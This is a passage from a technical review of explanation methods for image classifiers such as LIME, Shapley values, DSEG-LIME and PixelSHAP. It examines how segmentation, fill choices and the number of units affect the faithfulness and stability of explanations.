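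Explain Any Concept says the version without the shared layer scores much lower because a linear surrogate is too simple to imitate the classifier, but there may be other causes. The paper describes the trained part, h, as a simple linear network. If h is linear, the label scores that f′ computes, before they become probabilities, are sums of unit weights. ResNet-50's last layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 label scores, so freezing it still allows almost any set of unit weights. In that case the version without the shared layer could represent the same functions as EAC, and its lower score would come from differences in training. EAC's advantage over LIME would come from adding up evidence before the conversion to probabilities, and from learning from every label at once.

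The shared layer also limits EAC to networks that end in a layer of this kind, and the user must be able to read its weights. Sun and colleagues say that the method doesn't depend on a particular classifier, and they tested others besides ResNet-50. Knab and colleagues say that it can't be applied to arbitrary models, which is compatible with Sun and colleagues' claim. EAC doesn't work on a classifier behind a web service that returns only labels and probabilities, but LIME and direct sampling of Shapley values do.

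When Knab and colleagues ran both methods on the same 50 images with a ResNet, EAC took 326.7 seconds per image, DSEG-LIME took 8.0 and LIME with SLIC took 2.8. EAC did better on most of their checks, and its scores varied far less between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.002 against 0.021). The dense sampling explains at least part of that stability. Stable scores can still be wrong about the classifier if the surrogate makes the same error in every run.

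### PixelSHAP and models that answer in words

A vision-language model answers a question about a picture in free text, so there is no fixed label whose probability can serve as the score for computing Shapley values. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses the similarity between two answers instead. The model answers the question about the original picture, then about a copy with some objects hidden. A separate text model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for identical answers. An object is important if hiding it changes the answer. The method works with any model that accepts pictures, including commercial ones whose internals are not public.

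The value function doesn't measure whether the answer is right or which part of it changed. If hiding a parked van turns "a red car is turning left" into "the car turning left is red", the van gets some credit for the rewording.

The players in PixelSHAP are objects found by GroundingDINO, a network that locates objects from text descriptions, and outlined by SAM. PixelSHAP first hides each object on its own, then adds random combinations. Goldshmidt cites a 92% correlation between the first step and exact Shapley values, a figure from TokenSHAP, an earlier method for scoring the words of a prompt. The first step can miss the contribution of similar objects, which matters for images like Goldshmidt's motivating example, a street scene with several pedestrians. If two pedestrians are crossing, hiding either one may leave the answer "a pedestrian is crossing" intact, so both score zero in the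 first step. Exact Shapley values would split the credit between them. Correcting this requires enough random combinations.

To test PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt gave GPT-4o pictures from COCO with the objects marked. GPT-4o wrote a question about one object in each picture and named that object as the target. The test counts how often PixelSHAP ranks the target first. One baseline always chooses the object nearest the centre, and the other always chooses the largest object. The figures below use the method of hiding objects that ranked the target first most often for all four models. The third column gives the drop in answer similarity, in points, when the top-ranked object is hidden.

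| Model or baseline | Target ranked first | Drop in similarity | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% | 25.6 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 27.6 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 52.7% | 25.8 | 74 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 49.8% | 21.4 | 17 |
| Central object | 37.5% | 20.9 | 0 |
| Largest object | 22.7% | 23.7 | 0 |

Goldshmidt reports a gain of 23 to 30 percentage points over the central-object baseline "across models", but this range holds only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The gains for the two open models are 15 and 12 points. Stronger models may attend more precisely to the relevant object, as Goldshmidt suggests, but the test can't separate this from other explanations. If LLaVA answers a question about the bicycle by relying on the rider, a faithful explanation ranks the rider first and is scored as a miss. The test measures plausibility because its target is what GPT-4o identified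 as the subject of the question.

The drop in similarity is a closer measure of faithfulness, because it depends on how the model's answer changes when the object is hidden. PixelSHAP's lead on this measure is small. Hiding its top-ranked object lowered the similarity by 21 to 28 points, and hiding the largest object lowered it by 24. Large objects have an advantage, since hiding them changes more of the picture. Even so, on this evidence PixelSHAP is much better at finding the object a question is about than the object whose removal changes the answer most.

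A follow-up by the same author, *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), applies PixelSHAP to driving and replaces GPT-4o's targets with human ones. Three annotators worked on 250 street scenes and 250 COCO pictures. They picked an object at random, wrote a question that required attention to it, and kept only the scenes on which they largely agreed. The follow-up also reports that a scene with 10 to 15 objects typically takes 100 to 300 queries, or 30 to 60 seconds. Exact values would take between 1,024 and 32,768 queries. For ten objects, the exact calculation therefore needs only a few times more queries than the estimate, and it would credit both pedestrians.

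### Video

Shapley values were applied to video before segmentation networks were. *Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) treats each frame as a player to explain networks that recognise actions in short clips. Its approximation of the Shapley values requires computation that grows only in proportion to the number of frames. Frame scores show when something important happened but not which object was involved.

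Paiva and colleagues instead scored the objects that SAM 2 tracks through a video, so hiding a dancer blacks her out for the whole clip. The rest of LIME's procedure is unchanged. Pixels that SAM 2 doesn't assign to any object form one extra unit, so an object it misses shares a score with the other unassigned pixels and doesn't distort the scores of neighbouring objects.

Segmentation takes far longer than scoring. On a powerful consumer graphics card, a 300-frame video often took several hours, even with the smallest version of SAM 2.1, so Paiva and colleagues dropped every other frame. Fast camera movement and abrupt cuts also cause what they call cluster collapse, in which SAM 2 loses track of the objects, the segments break up, and the units no longer correspond to anything in particular.

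SAM 2 was compared with a version of SLIC that groups pixels across time as well as space. The test used 30 clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action videos, and three networks that had all classified every clip correctly.

| Network | Insertion, SLIC | Insertion, SAM 2 | Deletion, SLIC | Deletion, SAM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| TANet | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
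| TPN | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion. SAM 2 ties with SLIC in one comparison and does worse in the other five, though the insertion differences are small for a sample of only 30 clips. Paiva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that better segmentation gives more faithful explanations. They argue that these scores favour small units and undervalue explanations that keep objects whole. The argument has some merit, since removing a large unit at the start of the curve also removes pixels that aren't decisive. That is a reason to distrust the comparison, but it doesn't make the result evidence for SAM 2.

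Their other evidence is example clips. In a tap-dancing clip, the SLIC explanation highlights the dancer's shoes and the SAM 2 explanation highlights the whole dancer. Paiva and colleagues call the SAM 2 explanation more faithful because tap dancing involves the full body. But faithfulness depends on what the network uses, and it may well have learned to look at the shoes. To find out, one could show the network the dancer with her shoes hidden, and then the shoes alone. SAM 2's units allow this test only if the shoes are a unit of their own.

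## What the classifier sees when an object is removed

A photograph does not record what is behind an object, so removing the object means filling its pixels with something else, and the classifier always responds to that fill as well as to the object's absence.

Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with a probability of 0.90. On a photo of the same table without the banana, it would give 0.02, so the banana accounts for 0.88. If we instead fill the banana's outline with grey, the picture shows a curved grey shape on a table, and the classifier still gives "banana" 0.35. The measured drop is only 0.55, so the banana's score is too low by more than a third. LIME's default mean-colour fill probably makes this worse, because it would leave the shape yellow.

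Superpixels seldom cause this problem. If six superpixels cover the banana, a random sample hides all six with probability 1/64 and usually hides parts of the table too, so a clean silhouette almost never appears. If the banana is a single segment, half of the samples hide all of it.

Hiding a whole object has the advantage that no visible piece of the banana can stand in for a hidden one. But a large hole also makes the picture less like the photos the classifier was trained on, so the output may fall for reasons unrelated to the banana, which would make the banana's score too high.

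### How much a silhouette gives away

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, came close to testing the banana problem, using photos of birds. They used DeepLab, a semantic segmentation network, to outline the birds in 1,000 photos. They then replaced each bird in four ways and ran Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, on the results. One replacement came from an *inpainting* network, which fills a hole with generated content that fits the surroundings.

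| What replaces the bird | Photos still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photo) | 92.3% |
| A blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Random guessing among 1,000 labels would give 0.1%, so every fill left the classifier some information about the label. Blur leaves the most, since it keeps the bird's colours and rough shape. In a separate test on 2,000 photos, blurring the entire picture still left an average probability of 0.32 for the original label. Blurred objects are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones and grey objects 1.5 times, although Agarwal and Nguyen say in their introduction that the ratio is three for both.

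The noise result is harder to interpret. Noise leaves the same outline as grey but gives the lowest accuracy, perhaps because it also stops the classifier from using the rest of the photo, such as water or branches that hint at the species. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the bird has been properly removed or that the whole picture has become unreadable. The outline problem is probably worse for bananas than for these birds, because few other things are shaped like a banana, while a bird's silhouette rarely shows which of dozens of species it is.

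This effect is generally called *information leakage*. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measures how much information a mask's shape contains about the class by training a small network, ResNet-18, to predict the label from black-and-white masks alone. The masks contain almost as much information about the class as the pictures with filled holes. Filling the holes with a fixed colour preserves this information, because the mask can be recovered by looking for that colour. The paper proposes a fill that estimates hidden pixels from visible ones and adds noise. Its masks came from explanation methods rather than a segmenter, and its network was trained on masks, unlike an ordinary classifier. The result therefore doesn't show how much of this information an ordinary classifier uses.

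The evidence on mean colour also comes from superpixels. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels and finds that filling each one with its own mean colour hides less from the classifier than using any single colour for all of them. The gap widens as the superpixels get smaller and more uniform. This suggests that mean colour should hide a large, varied object such as a parked bicycle better than a banana, because it removes most of the bicycle's detail.

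Softening the edge of the fill doesn't solve the problem either. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) studies fills that, as in RISE, are strongest at the centre of a unit and fade towards its border, so the fills themselves create no sharp edge. But the border of an object segment is the object's real contour, so a fading fill would leave a yellow rim around the missing banana.

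### When the fill looks like something else

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied the opposite error, *missingness bias*, in which the fill itself changes the prediction. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photos and ran a ResNet-50 on them. As they blacked out more squares, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the picture black, most of the new labels had nothing to do with the photo. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first.

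This makes LIME's explanations depend heavily on the fill colour. Jain and colleagues explained the same ResNet-50 predictions with eight different colours, and the top-ranked squares for any two colours agreed hardly more than those of random explanations would. When they tested the explanations by blacking out the top-ranked squares, the label changed about as fast with random rankings as with LIME's.

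SLIC superpixels gave similar results, but Jain and colleagues didn't test object segments. The bias was weaker for very large squares, the largest of which measured 56 by 56 pixels and covered a sixteenth of the picture. DSEG-LIME's 21 segments are slightly smaller than that on average, so the bias is probably weaker for them too.

Retraining the ResNet on photos with half of the squares blacked out reduced the bias, and LIME's explanations then did better than random ones. But the retrained network is a different classifier, so its explanations may not hold for the original, which is the one a user wants to understand.

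In medical images, the fill can look like one of the classes. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024) explain a ResNet-50 that sorts breast ultrasound images into normal, benign and malignant. Their method, Lesion Concept Explainer (LCE), gets its units from a version of SAM fine-tuned on medical images and computes Shapley values on the classifier itself, without a surrogate. The classifier gave an entirely black image a 96% probability of being benign, and they point out that a benign tumour looks much like a black block.

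Shapley values divide the difference between the classifier's output for the full image and its output with everything hidden. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 0.98 probability of being benign, and blacking out the whole image changes that by only 0.02. That leaves only 0.02 to divide among the units, and even the tumour that the diagnosis is based on may score almost nothing. In a malignant image, blacking out healthy tissue adds something that resembles a benign tumour. This lowers the probability of "malignant", so the healthy tissue wrongly gets a positive score.

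Kong and colleagues replaced the black with random pixels that match the mean and variance of the dataset. *IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope images of tissue, describes a similar fill that draws each pixel from the image's own range of intensities. It describes this as more realistic than black or blur but notes that it can still introduce artefacts. Random pixels have the right brightness but lack the texture of an ultrasound image, so it would be worth running the classifier on an image made only of random pixels, as Kong and colleagues did with black.

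The 96% figure is evidence about a fill colour. It involves no segments at all, and the same distortion would affect superpixels.

### Filling the hole with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen also built LIME-G, a version of LIME that fills removed superpixels with the output of an inpainting network, DeepFill-v1, instead of grey. They divided each photo into 50 superpixels and used a ResNet-50 as the classifier. The ResNet-50 gave 20.5% of the grey samples one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. The labels of the inpainted samples were spread almost evenly.

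LIME-G improved the deletion score on both datasets, from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on Places365, a collection of scenes. The deletion test blanked out pixels instead of inpainting them, so this improvement did not come from testing LIME-G with its own fill. Its explanations also changed less from one random seed to the next, except mostly on photos of birds and medium-sized objects, where grey fill was more stable. Object segments seem most natural for those photos, so the gain may be smaller there.

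An inpainting network fills a removed region based on the pixels that remain. In 50 bird photos, Agarwal and Nguyen found that DeepFill-v1 replaced the bird with a realistic background. When they removed the background instead, the network put feathers and beaks in its replacement. LIME hides the background segment in half of its samples, so this failure would be common. If the extra feathers raise the probability of the bird label, the background's score will be too low.

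The inpainting network may also fill the hole with a new object. A banana-shaped hole in a bowl of fruit could easily become another banana, and the classifier would then see no change. A user could inpaint each hole several times and average the classifier's outputs, but this multiplies the computing time. DeepFill-v1 takes 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics card and 1.5 seconds without one. Inpainting each sample once therefore adds 200 seconds to default LIME, which uses 1,000 samples, or 25 minutes without the card. For DSEG-LIME's 256 samples, it adds 51 seconds, or more than six minutes without the card.

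### Masking inside the network

Some classifiers can process a picture with a region missing, so no fill colour has to be chosen. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a *token*, a list of numbers that includes the square's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues hid a region by leaving out its tokens. Their transformer, ViT-S, kept its prediction even with large parts of the picture missing. Dropping tokens worked better than blacking out pixels, although blacking out pixels also harmed the transformer less than it harmed the ResNet.

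In their test closest to object removal, they used 21,634 COCO photos containing people. They removed the area inside each person's bounding box, except where another object's box overlapped it, and checked whether networks trained to list the objects in a photo still listed the same other objects. The transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's. Because the removed areas were rectangles or parts of rectangles, the test doesn't measure leakage through a person's outline.

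Tokens don't follow object boundaries, so dropping every token that a hidden region touches, as Jain and colleagues did, removes too much. For example, a square object 80 pixels wide that is out of line with the grid touches 36 tokens, so hiding it removes 9,216 pixels instead of 6,400, or 44% more. A token on the border between two segments is dropped when either one is hidden, so both segments get credit for it, much as with overlapping masks. The removed area has a coarse staircase outline, which should leak less about the object's shape than a sharp contour, but it still leaks some because the remaining tokens carry their positions.

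Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 slide small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so they can't skip part of the input this way. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe a workaround used by HU-MCD, a concept method built on SAM segments. Its masking simulates running the network on an irregularly shaped input. Like token dropping, this requires access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on a classifier behind a web service.

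### Five fills on SAM segments

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared fills on SAM segments directly. They hid randomly chosen units, a few at first and finally all of them, and averaged the probability that the classifier still gave the original label. They treat a high average as a sign of a reliable fill, because the classifier can still use what remains of the picture. They tested these five fills:

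- the mean colour of the whole dataset
- pixels from a random training photo
- a single colour taken from the picture itself
- an older inpainting algorithm that works from the surrounding pixels
- inpainting with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators

Diffusion inpainting gave the highest average. On a vision transformer, its results were close to those of dropping tokens, both in the output and in the network's internal activations. Because the two methods work very differently, their agreement is some evidence that both approximate the real absence of the object. Pixels from another photo did badly, even though they are natural, because they don't fit the rest of the picture.

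Blücher and colleagues then compared squares, SAM segments and two versions of SLIC segments, using photos with about 75 units each. With the three simple fills, SAM segments gave the highest average, which they link to leakage through the outline. With the two inpainting fills, the average fell as the units followed the picture's contents more closely, because, they explain, an object-shaped piece is hard to blend into its surroundings. They conclude that SAM is generally not worth using to make hiding more reliable.

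The measure doesn't separate a good fill from a leaky one, because the average is high both when the visible units remain usable, as intended, and when the hidden units are still recognisable. SAM's high averages may also have another cause. If a dog is one segment, it often stays whole while other units are hidden, whereas hiding random squares soon damages it. Inpainting could then reverse the order, because a network can restore a dog from the parts between missing squares but not once the whole dog is gone. If so, SAM's low average with inpainting is partly what proper removal should produce. Blücher and colleagues didn't test outlines alone, so we can't use their data to distinguish between these explanations. Many of the segments were also probably parts rather than whole objects, since each photo had 75 units.

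The fill mattered much more than the shape of the units. This is how far the average typically moved when they varied one choice:

| Choice | Typical variation in the average |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of units | 0.074 |
| Classifier | 0.055 |
| Shape of the units | 0.037 |

The choices also interact. Larger units worked better with the simple fills, and smaller ones with inpainting. Results for SAM segments varied least between fills, which is a point in their favour if leakage isn't the reason. Two ResNet-50s responded very differently to mean-colour fill because one had been trained on heavily altered pictures and had learned to ignore blank patches. A fill that works on one classifier may therefore fail on another.

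### Testing explanations with a fill

The fill can also change which explanation method ranks best in a test. Blücher and colleagues ranked several explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photos in 40 set-ups, which varied the fill, the number of units and the classifier. Removing the most important units first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. Combining the two tests by measuring the area between their curves produced 7. They didn't vary the shape of the units here, so it's unknown whether the combined measure is as stable for semantic segments.

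Shapley values scored best on the combined measure when the explanation and the test used the same fill. In a test with 25 units that filled removed regions with the older inpainting algorithm, they scored 0.47 when computed with that fill and 0.40 when computed with mean colour. The best competing method, which uses the network's internals, scored 0.35. Shapley values ranked first with either fill here, but a difference of 0.07 could easily change which of two segmenters ranks higher when their scores are close. The preservation and deletion checks also depend on the fill.

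Kumar and Ahuja go further and reject deletion tests for concept-based explanations. They argue that nobody knows how to delete a concept without disturbing others, and that a network's output on unrealistic pictures may have little to do with its normal behaviour. They cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on such pictures to hide its reliance on undesirable features. The objection also applies to LIME and Shapley values, since both compute their scores from a model's outputs on such pictures, but it doesn't show how large the error is for a typical photo.

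Synthetic images would let us measure that error. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created artificial birds whose parts, such as the beak, can be removed one at a time without leaving a hole. We could compare the classifier's output on a bird rendered without a beak to its output on the same bird with the beak greyed out, blurred or inpainted. The difference would be the error due to the fill, at least for artificial birds.

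## The number and size of the units

DSEG-LIME's segments follow objects, unlike LIME's default superpixels, and there are fewer of them, about 21 per picture instead of about 60. Using fewer units makes LIME's scores more repeatable even if the units are meaningless. An experiment that compares a few segments with many superpixels therefore can't separate the effect of following objects from the effect of using fewer units.

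### Why few units give steadier scores

LIME estimates one coefficient per unit from a fixed number of perturbed images. Suppose it has n images and d units, and let σ be the standard deviation of the part of the classifier's output that the linear surrogate can't reproduce. If we ignore LIME's weights, regression theory puts the random error of each coefficient at roughly

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n-d}}$$

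The error grows slowly with d until d gets close to n. The scores shrink much faster as d increases, because more units share roughly the same total. The table below is based on the total of 0.85 from the dog and guitar example, divided equally among the units, with an assumed σ of 0.1. The last column gives the number of images needed to make the scores as precise, relative to their size, as they are with 21 units and 256 images.

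| Units | Score of each unit | Error with 256 images | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 256 |
| 60 | 0.014 | 0.014 | about 2,000 |
| 200 | 0.004 | 0.027 | about 21,500 |

With 60 units that share the total equally, the error is as large as each unit's score. In real pictures the shares are unequal, so a dominant unit would still stand out, but the order of the minor ones would be mostly due to chance. *SAM* (2020), which is about explanation methods and is unrelated to Segment Anything, found that LIME's maps change with the random seed and the number of samples.

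Garreau and Mardaoui proved a bound on how many samples are enough for LIME's scores to settle near their limit. The bound grows with the seventh power of the number of units, so going from 21 units to 60 multiplies it by about 1,550. With LIME's default kernel it also contains the factor e⁶⁴, which makes it far too pessimistic for practical use. They concede that it gives poor control when there are many units.

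Besides the total number of units, it matters how many must be visible at once for the classifier to respond. Suppose the segmenter cuts a shape into ten pieces, and the detector outputs 1 only when the whole shape is visible. A random sample shows all ten pieces with probability 1/1,024. In about 38% of runs, none of LIME's default 1,000 samples would show the whole shape, so every score would be zero. If a single segment contains the shape, half of the samples show it, whether the picture has 20 units or 200. Units that follow objects can therefore help even when they don't reduce the total number of units, provided that the classifier responds to whole objects.

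In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) documented a similar failure on a real network. With 21 units, about 95% of LIME's samples show between 28% and 72% of the units. With 200 units, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%. The network gives many photos a probability close to zero when about half their superpixels are hidden, so the regression has almost no variation to explain. Rashid and colleagues took 150 ImageNet photos, tuned Quickshift to give 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, and ran LIME ten times on each version with 1,000 samples. In a photo that a ResNet-50 labelled "hyena" with 99.46% probability, the scores picked out a clear region at 50 superpixels, but shrank and became more alike as the number of superpixels rose.

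Their remedy keeps the superpixels but changes the sampling. For each sample, they draw a random number q between 0 and 1 and show each unit with probability q, so nearly complete pictures become as common as half-hidden ones. They then use a weight to correct for the pictures that this oversamples. The new scores differ more from one another, and the surrogate's average R² is higher.

However, the correction undoes much of the change. With 200 units, a picture with 100 showing gets a correction weight of about 11, and one with 180 showing gets about 10⁻³¹, so nearly complete pictures have almost no influence on the fit. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 pictures are equivalent to about 125 equally weighted ones, fewer than the 200 coefficients. A regression with more coefficients than data can fit almost anything, so the higher R² at 200 units may partly reflect overfitting.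 At 50 units, the pictures are equivalent to about 250 equally weighted ones, so the problem doesn't arise. Using fewer units seems to be the safer remedy.

### A blank grid against superpixels

If the number of units matters this much, a few meaningless units should work better than many superpixels. Telnoff and colleagues tested something close to this on RVL-CDIP, the collection of scanned documents with the identification codes, which has 400,000 greyscale pages in 16 categories. They trained a ResNet-50 on it and explained its predictions for three categories it often confuses: invoices, budgets and forms. They hid units by filling them with black and varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000.

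They compared Quickshift and SLIC with two alternatives. The first uses the boxes that a trained text-recognition system draws around each piece of text. The second divides the page into a grid of 4 by 4 rectangles. To measure consistency, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and computed the Spearman correlation between runs, which is 1 when two runs rank the units in the same order.

| Units | Consistency | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
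|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |

The grid has the highest consistency of all the methods and also beats SLIC on R² and insertion, although it cuts through text and tables. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that stability depends strongly on how well the units match the structure of the document, and they group the grid with the "document-aware" methods. But a 4 by 4 grid divides every image the same way, whatever it shows. It has only 16 units, while SLIC had at least 71 on one page, where it ranked an identification code 71st. A good part of the improvement over superpixels must come from having fewer and larger units.

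The grid does worse than both superpixel methods on deletion. The paper gives the grid's deletion score as 0.389 in the text and 0.126 in the table, but the ranking is the same with either figure. The figure in the text is probably a copying mistake, since the table lists 0.389 as the insertion score of a different segmentation.

The superpixels' deletion scores are hard to interpret. Quickshift has a very good deletion score and a very bad insertion score. The classifier's confidence apparently drops sharply soon after the first regions turn black and recovers only when nearly the whole image has been restored. A classifier that loses confidence whenever parts of the image are black would produce both results, however good the ranking was. Removing the units in random order would show how much of the low deletion score comes from the ranking.

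### More units around the same text

Telnoff and colleagues also ran a series that better isolates the effect of the number of units. They kept the text boxes and divided the rest of the page into more and more cells.

| Rest of the page | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
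| 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The text boxes are the same in every row, so the steady fall in consistency comes from the extra units. From the 10 by 10 grid onwards, the explanations are less consistent than SLIC's, even though every piece of text still has its own unit. Segmentations with few units also reached high consistency with fewer samples.

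R² rises again in the last two rows while consistency and insertion keep getting worse, and the rise may be an artefact. A regression with d units and n samples reaches an R² of about d/n even when the outputs are pure noise. With 300 units and 1,000 samples, that is 0.30, more than the 0.285 in the last row. This can't be settled because the table doesn't include the number of samples, but the same effect could explain why Quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC but a much lower consistency. For 16 grid cells and the same number of samples, the chance level is below 0.02, so the grid's 0.508 is a real fit. Comparing R² between segmentations with different numbers of units requires adjusting for this effect or computing R² on samples not used to fit the regression.

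The first row complicates the case for the text boxes. Their clearest advantages over the grid are in insertion (0.764 against 0.589) and deletion (0.031 against 0.126), and meaningful units might explain this part of the gain. But insertion fell to 0.179 when Telnoff and colleagues added the rest of the page as a single extra unit. One possible reason is that, with text boxes only, the blank paper belongs to no unit and always stays visible, so the insertion test would start from an ordinary page with black bars over the text. With the paper as a unit, the test starts from a completely black image, and the classifier may recognise little until the paper returns.

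Telnoff and colleagues don't explain how they treated those pixels, so this is a guess. It also doesn't explain the worse deletion score, since deletion starts from the full page in both versions. In any case, the text boxes' lead depends on how the blank parts of the page are handled. The scores also vary widely around their averages, by 0.30 for the text boxes' insertion score and 0.20 for the grid's.

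The shortcut test with the identification codes is better evidence for meaningful units. Most of the codes that ranked first with text boxes ranked far down with SLIC. The number of units can't explain this, because SLIC had plenty, but they were in the wrong places and too large around the code. Where the classifier depended very heavily on the code, the code still scored high with SLIC, even though it was split across several superpixels.

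The test didn't include the 4 by 4 grid, which would probably do badly. Each cell covers a sixteenth of the page, so the cell with the code would also contain much other content. A high score for that cell would be perfectly repeatable but wouldn't single out the code. Text boxes avoid this trade-off because they can be small where the content is small without dividing the rest of the page as finely.

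Segmentation also strongly affects explanations of natural photos. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, conclude that how a picture is divided and whether the resulting map is smoothed matter more than how the regions are hidden and scored, for example with Shapley values or LIME's regression.

### Splitting the best segments into parts

DSEG-LIME has an optional second round that splits only the top-level segments ranked highest in the first round. This is meant to give fine units where they matter without dividing the whole image finely. The user chooses how many segments to split. In a photo of an airliner, the first round picks the whole aircraft and the second picks its body. A banana has no parts in the segment tree, so both rounds give the same explanation.

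Splitting only the highest-scoring segments keeps the number of coefficients low, which greatly reduces the error, as the table above shows. But a segment that scores low in the first round is never split, so the second round can't find a small cue inside it.

Knab and colleagues used EfficientNetB4 to compare the second round with SLIC on 100 pictures. The ranges cover plain LIME and its three variants. The "second network" is EfficientNetB3, which had to agree with EfficientNetB4 when given the same explanation.

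| Measure | DSEG-LIME, second round | SLIC |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation check | 63–70 | 74–75 |
| Deletion check | 45–52 | 39–40 |
| Preservation check, noisy pictures | 63–65 | 72 |
| Deletion check, noisy pictures | 52–54 | 40–41 |
| Preservation check, second network | 51–53 | 54–55 |
| Deletion check, second network | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| Spread of scores between runs | 0.014–0.016 | 0.011–0.012 |

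SLIC does better on all three preservation checks. DSEG-LIME still does better on the deletion check with the original network, but by 6 to 12 pictures, compared with more than 30 for whole objects. With the second network, it no longer leads on that check.

A likely reason is that the classifier can recognise most objects in more than one way. If we hide an airliner's body, the classifier may keep the label because the wings and tail are still visible, but hiding the whole aircraft removes all of that evidence at once. Much of the lead at the top level therefore seems to come from the size of the object segments. The total area of the explanation can't be the reason, because it hardly changed on Knab and colleagues' measure of size, from 0.17–0.18 in the first round to 0.16–0.17 in the second. They describe the second-round explanations as smaller and more detailed, which the example pictures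 support better than the averages do.

The comparison also isn't matched for the number of units. Knab and colleagues tuned SLIC to give about as many units as DSEG-LIME's first round, but they don't report how many the second round had. More units, or smaller units with weaker effects, could explain the larger spread of scores between runs. A fairer control would also give SLIC a second round, dividing its best superpixels into smaller ones and scoring those. If SLIC then lost as many pictures on the deletion check as DSEG-LIME did, the drop would be an effect of small units in general and little evidence about object parts.

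Knab and colleagues claim elsewhere that DSEG-LIME is more stable than the other segmenters as the number of units increases. They illustrate this with one photo of a gorilla, explained eight times with each segmenter. SAM put the gorilla into one clearly outlined segment whose score stayed steady, while the scores from most of the other methods varied widely. Watershed was steadier than the other conventional methods because it produced many very large segments, so this is again an effect of segment size.

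### Sign flips

Another result appears to show a large advantage for semantic segments. Knab and colleagues put their segments into SLICE, a version of LIME that removes spurious superpixels and adapts how it perturbs the picture. They ran it eight times on each of 50 pictures and counted the units whose scores supported the label in one run and opposed it in another. The average was 2.6 units per picture with DSEG-LIME's segments and 31.3 with Quickshift's.

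These figures are counts, and Quickshift produced more units, as Knab and colleagues point out, but they don't report how many. If Quickshift gave about 60 units per picture, as in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, half of them changed sign, compared with about 12% of DSEG-LIME's 21 units. If it gave 250, the two shares would be about equal. Either number is possible, since Quickshift can divide one photo into 695 units.

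Even a difference in shares wouldn't necessarily come from following objects, because most units in a finely divided picture have a true score close to zero, and a small random error can change the sign of such a score. In the same experiment, Knab and colleagues also measured how similar the rankings were between runs, adjusting for the number of units by using the smaller of the two segment counts for both methods. The two methods scored about the same, with Quickshift at roughly 0.97.

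## Fidelity tests of semantic segments against superpixels

In their main test, Knab and colleagues adjusted SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb's method and Watershed until each gave about as many segments as SAM, so that the number of units would not decide the result. The classifier was EfficientNetB4, and the 100 images were 97 photographs from ImageNet and COCO and three images generated with DALL-E. They chose the images to cover many kinds of animals and objects, and most of the labels name a single thing, such as a gorilla, a banana or a violin. Such images suit a method whose units are objects, and crowded street scenes might give a different result.

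The counts below are out of 100 and come from plain LIME. The "second network" is again EfficientNetB3.

| Check | DSEG-LIME | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Preservation, different background | 63 | 36 | 19 | 29 | 24 |
| Deletion | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Preservation, noisy pictures | 76 | 72 | 58 | 62 | 71 |
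| Deletion, noisy pictures | 68 | 40 | 32 | 39 | 48 |
| Preservation, second network | 64 | 54 | 49 | 49 | 54 |
| Deletion, second network | 69 | 49 | 39 | 42 | 47 |

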